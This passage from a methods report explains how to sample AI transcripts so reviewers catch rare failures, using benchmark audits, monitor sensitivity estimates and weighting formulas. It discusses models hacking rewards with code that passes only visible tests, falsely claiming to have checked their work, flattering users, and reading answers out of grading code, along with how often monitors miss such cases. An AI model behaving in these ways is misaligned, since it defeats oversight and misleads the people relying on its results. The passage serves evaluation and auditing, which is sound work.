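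Google DeepMind's agent also missed the behavior, although it could have asked what to wear to a wedding, a question that brings out the assumption. It found that the altered model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer described itself as an AI when people asked for medical help. Google DeepMind argues that these changes were more noticeable than the intended one, and so blames the test model more than the agent. But this situation is ordinary for someone looking for a hidden problem, because training changes many things at once and the largest differences attract attention first.

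The settings used in a comparison can also hide a change. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested them with questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased, but only with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, which is the default, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. A comparison in the default setting would therefore have found almost nothing, even though a customer who later turned reasoning off to save money would have gotten worse answers.

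Measurements of the model's internal activity had risen steadily with the harmful share. Comparing two models internally could therefore reveal some changes that don't show in their answers. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that compares internal features and can flag thousands of differences between two models, of which only a small fraction may matter. It suggests that such a tool might have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the researchers had tried it only on open models.

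## Published advice, and how to combine samples

Comparing checkpoints doesn't reveal the flaws they share, and each of the other rules misses something different, so a reader with limited time has to combine rules. Several groups have published advice on how to do this, though few have measured how well it works.

### What experienced readers recommend

Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling transcripts of different lengths and from every score category, such as passes and failures. They also suggest reading runs with extreme scores, runs that barely passed or failed, tasks where scores varied widely between attempts, runs that ended near a message or step limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

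Some of these choices depend on the type of score. Runs near a pass mark are a good place to look for small grading errors, since a small error there can change the result, but a log that records only pass or fail can't show which runs were close. Either kind of log shows which tasks had varying results. With pass/fail scores, though, sorting tasks by variance doesn't suit someone looking for hacks, because a lone success on a hard task is more likely to be false but ends up far down the list. A task that passes a share *p* of the time has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for five passes in ten attempts and 0.09 for one in ten.

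To cover more transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and only the start and end of others. If a reader covers three times as many transcripts this way but notices half as many cases per transcript, the expected number of findings rises by half. For behavior (d), the false claim to have checked the work, the expected number may fall to zero, because the evidence is in the tool calls in the middle.

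Husain and Shankar list five methods for choosing records of a deployed system, from the most exploratory to the most targeted:

| Method | How it chooses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every record the same chance | A small batch can miss rare cases |
| Clustering | Groups similar records and takes some from each group | The result depends on how the program measures similarity |
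| Data analysis | Takes extreme values, such as slow responses or many tool calls | An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality |
| Classification | Takes records that a model flags as likely failures | It favors problems the model already knows how to find |
| Feedback | Takes records with complaints from users | It misses problems that users don't report |

They advise beginners to explore first and rely more on targeted methods as they learn, but to keep some random records in every batch. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, also start with a random sample. If it contains few problems, they suggest writing new prompts that test the system's instructions. AI Evals FAQ's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 new records every two to four weeks, and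 10 to 20 a week in between, mostly outliers.

Dubois and colleagues, like Husain and Shankar, use length and signs of trouble to find rare failures, and want readers to look at several kinds of transcript. Husain and Shankar always include some random samples, while Dubois and colleagues treat them as one option among several. Neither group says what share of the reading should be random, and Husain and Shankar write that finding the right mix requires experimentation. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what the field knows comes from "informal experiments and anecdotal experience". Both groups' advice reflects a lot of practice, but neither group reports testing it on a log whose full contents they knew.

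### A blind comparison of three methods

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) compared the results of three ways to select transcripts. They work at DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company. The transcripts came from τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated airline and retail customers. The researchers drew 100 at random, 100 with at least ten customer messages, and 100 with their own method, which looks for *signals*, simple patterns such as a customer asking for a human or an agent repeating a failed tool call. Three annotators labeled all 300 in shuffled order without knowing which method had picked each one.

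A transcript counted as informative if it gave a developer enough evidence to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

| Method | Informative, all transcripts | Informative, failed runs | Informative, successful runs | Failed runs in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 76% | 41% | 37 |
| Long conversations | 74% | 84% | 50% | 70 |
| Signals | 82% | 96% | 67% | 52 |

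To collect ten informative transcripts, a developer would have to read about 19 random ones or 12 chosen by signals. Long conversations were informative more often than random ones partly because more of them were failures. A random sample with 70 failures and 30 successes would have been about 65% informative, which accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points between the two. For signals, the larger share of failures accounts for only 5 of the 28 points over random sampling. The 8-point gap between signals and long conversations could be due to chance.

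The annotators agreed only moderately about what was informative. The measure also doesn't show which behaviors a method misses. A false claim to have checked the work, or a hack that ran smoothly, would probably set off none of the signals.

### Auditing benchmarks with monitors and people

Mohl and colleagues come closer to measuring what selection misses. They used language-model monitors to look for flaws in *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, and had people read transcripts that the monitors had flagged and others that they hadn't. They looked for four kinds of flaw:

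- *Ground truth access* means that the model can get the answer without doing the task. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, one task required running three scripts and reporting the labels on a plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting code instead.
- *Tool failure* means that a missing package, a broken service or a similar fault prevents the model from finishing.
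- *Answer format ambiguity* means that the instructions leave out something the grader requires. One CORE-Bench task asks for the color of a line and rejects "light blue" because it expects "blue".
- *Guessing vulnerability* means that a model has a good chance of passing by guessing. Some models correctly guessed that a paper's *p*-value was "<0.05" without doing the analysis.

Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if people read them, or about 120 if a monitor with an assumed sensitivity of 50% does. Both figures also assume that people check every flag, so that no false alarms remain. For a stricter limit of 2.5%, their appendix gives 199 transcripts at 50% sensitivity, but the formula gives 239. The formula gives 199 for a limit of 3%.

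To measure the monitors' real sensitivity, they needed confirmed cases. A random sample would have contained few flaws, so they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The table shows results for monitors based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column applies the formula to the weaker monitor's measured sensitivity.

| Flaw | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either one | Clean transcripts needed to rule out 5%, weaker monitor |
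|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 62 | 70% | 42% | 75% | 142 |
| Answer format ambiguity | 20 | 25% | 45% | 61% | 239 |
| Guessing vulnerability | 19 | 93% | 44% | 93% | 135 |
| Tool failure | 10 | 74% | 17% | 78% | 351 |

One monitor alone often caught fewer than half of the cases, so 120 clean transcripts wouldn't have been enough. Counting a flag from either monitor raised the estimated catch rate above 50% for every flaw. It also raised more false alarms, and the two monitors together flagged between 13% and 20% of sound transcripts.

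These sensitivities are rough estimates. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw and didn't reach that number for any of them. With ten cases of tool failure, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 42% to 100%. If a flaw affects 10% of transcripts, a reader would need about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 cases.

The reviewers could also see the monitors' output. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding it, because a person who knows a monitor found nothing may read less carefully. Any cases reviewers missed for this reason would make the monitors look more sensitive than they are.

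A clean transcript also doesn't prove that a task is sound. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave models the correct solution, the models often did the work themselves, so the transcript seldom showed that the answer had been available.

### Correcting for uneven selection

GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of answer format ambiguity, or 70%, but the table lists its sensitivity as 25% because of *inverse-probability weighting*. People read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts than of the flagged ones, so each of the six cases that GPT-5.4 missed is weighted to represent several others that nobody read.

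The method counts each transcript as one divided by its chance of selection. For a pool of *N* transcripts, the estimated base rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum covers the transcripts that people read, $y_i$ is 1 if transcript *i* shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts. A reader opens 50 flagged ones at random and finds 20 cases, then opens 50 unflagged ones at random and finds 1. Cases make up 21% of the transcripts read, but each flagged transcript had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and each unflagged one a 1 in 180 chance. The 20 flagged cases therefore represent 400 transcripts, and the unflagged case represents 180. This gives an estimate of 580 cases, or 5.8% of the pool.

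That one case accounts for almost a third of the estimate. The table shows how the estimate changes if the reader finds a different number of unflagged cases.

| Cases in 50 unflagged reads | Estimated base rate | Estimated sensitivity of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 69% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 53% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 43% |

One case in 50 is compatible with true rates among unflagged transcripts from about 0.05% to 11%, so even if the flagged count is right, the base rate could be from 4% to nearly 14%. If the reader had found no cases in the 50, there could still be up to about 540 among the unflagged transcripts, by the rule of three. The reader should then report a range of 4% to 9.4%, rather than reporting 4% and assuming the monitor caught every case.

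Medical researchers have the same problem when most of the patients who have a biopsy had a positive screening test. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in which the weighted sensitivity of a scan is 57% if biopsies reveal five missed cancers, 87% if they reveal one, and 100% if none. They also cite a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

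Reading equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts therefore mainly helps to collect examples. In the invented audit, it found 21 cases, while 100 random reads would have found about six. It made the estimated rate only slightly more precise, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points instead of about 2.3.

Weighting can't correct for transcripts that had no chance of being selected. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning errors in eleven languages, generally excluded very long outputs to save reviewers' time. This mostly affected the model that wrote the longest answers. In the invented run, the same exclusion would remove every case of endless repetition.

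### Dividing 100 reads

In the invented run, a reader could choose 50 rollouts at random, 25 from the top 1% by reward and 25 from the longest 0.4%. The table compares this with reading 100 random rollouts. It assumes that the reward is continuous and puts every hack in the top 1%, and that the reader recognizes every case.

| Behavior | 100 random reads | Divided reads |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Code written to pass only the visible tests | 39% | Over 99.9% |
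| (b) Repetition up to the length limit | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| (c) A flattering opening | 97% | At least 83% |
| (d) A false claim to have checked the work | 63% | 63% |
| Upper bound on the base rate of a behavior with no findings | 3% | 6% |

Half of the rollouts in the top 1% are hacks and half of the longest 0.4% are repetition, so reading 25 from each group will almost certainly turn up both problems. The figure for flattery is based only on the 50 random reads. It rises to 97% if flattery is as common in the other two groups as in the whole pool.

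The chance of seeing a false claim stays at 63% because false claims make up 1% of all three groups. But someone who finds none doesn't know that. False claims could be missing from the top-reward and longest outputs but common everywhere else, so only the 50 random reads can support a bound on the whole pool. That bound is 3/50, or 6%. The other 50 reads come from at most 1.4% of the pool. Finding no examples of a behavior in 25 top-reward rollouts limits its rate to about 12% in that group, but places no limit on its rate in the other 99% of rollouts.

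The reader can still use weights to estimate how common the hacks are. If 12 of the 25 rollouts read from the top-reward group are hacks, the estimate is about 980 hacks among the 2,048 rollouts in that group, or 0.48% of the pool. If one of the 50 random reads were a hack with an ordinary reward, it would add about 2 percentage points and make the estimate five times as high.

With groups as rich as these, the reader doesn't need 25 reads from each. Ten from each would still give a 99.9% chance of seeing each behavior, and would leave 80 random reads, with a bound of about 4%. But the reader doesn't know beforehand how rich the groups are. If hacks made up only 10% of the top rewards, ten reads would have a 65% chance of including one, and 25 would have a 93% chance. It makes sense to read ten from each group, then decide whether to continue.

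With a pass/fail reward, the plan helps much less with (a). Replacing the top 1% with 25 random passing outputs gives a 43% chance of seeing a hack, which is hardly better than reading 100 random outputs.

The divided sample will still miss most rare behaviors that occur in outputs with ordinary rewards and lengths. If the model gives dangerous answers to 5 of the 12,800 prompts, the 50 random reads have about a 2% chance of including one. They have a 22% chance of including the short episode from two consecutive training steps. The reader will probably see flattery, but not enough cases to tell that it is growing.

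### Letting early findings guide later reading

In *adaptive selection*, the labels on the first transcripts help determine which ones to read next. Husain and Shankar describe a setup where a coding agent groups similar records and offers a few from each group. Each time a person labels one, the agent updates its list of failure types and looks for similar or different cases.

This can save a lot of reading. Suppose the reader finds one hack and notices that its program is very short. If all the hacks are among the shortest tenth of passing rollouts, as in the earlier example, reading 20 rollouts from that tenth would turn up two or three, while reading 20 at random would probably turn up none.

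Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) used adaptive selection in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* to study code that passes its tests but is insecure. They ran seven agent systems on 150 tasks in three rounds of 50. The first round covered many types of security weakness in proportion to their frequency in one dataset. The second focused on patterns that had recurred or were hard to classify, and the third on patterns with few examples. They confirmed 170 insecure solutions of ten types among 1,030 attempts.

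Bai and colleagues say they wanted to cover the range of failures, not to achieve "statistical representativeness". The 170 cases therefore don't give a failure rate for the original pool of 1,236 tasks. People reviewed only solutions that automatic checks had flagged, so the count also leaves out any insecure code those checks missed.

Adaptive selection can also guide which new outputs to generate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies which prompts deserve more attempts after a brief initial test. A prompt on which the model fails 2% of the time has a 28% chance of showing a failure in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. The paper distinguishes this search from *active testing*, which chooses examples to estimate a model's overall performance efficiently.

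Early findings can narrow the search too much. A reader who finds a hack and spends the remaining time only on short passing rollouts will find more hacks but miss any endless repetition, which always gets zero reward. They may also conclude that hacking is the model's main problem because they have found so many hacks.

Wrong labels can also mislead the search. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case where active testing failed on SST-2, a set of sentences labeled as positive or negative. Of the 45 examples whose labels the tested model found most surprising, 75% were mislabeled. Removing those 45 reduced the problem, and removing the 136 most surprising fixed it. A reader who finds something unexpected should similarly have someone else check it before choosing dozens of similar transcripts.

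Mixing in random selections limits the narrowing. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method for choosing which texts people should label, in which a program predicts where a language model is likely to have made mistakes. The method selects texts in proportion to the predicted error but mixes in 10% uniform sampling. If $w_i$ is the predicted error for text *i*, its chance on each draw is

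$$q_i = 0.9\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{0.1}{N}$$

Every text keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have in a uniform sample, so no text can count for more than ten times its usual weight. This makes the weighted estimates more stable, but a 10% random share doesn't protect much against overlooking something new. Of 100 reads, about ten would be random, and a behavior missing from all ten could still occur in 26% of the pool.

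To calculate weights later, the reader must record each transcript's chance of selection when drawing it, which is impossible when choosing by hunch. A simpler approach is to draw the random part of the sample before reading anything, read all of it whatever turns up, and let the findings guide only the rest. The random part can still be used to bound the failure rate in the whole pool. Even so, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an initial review of about 100 transcripts can't give a stable rate for a rare failure, and recommends a separate sampling design for that purpose.
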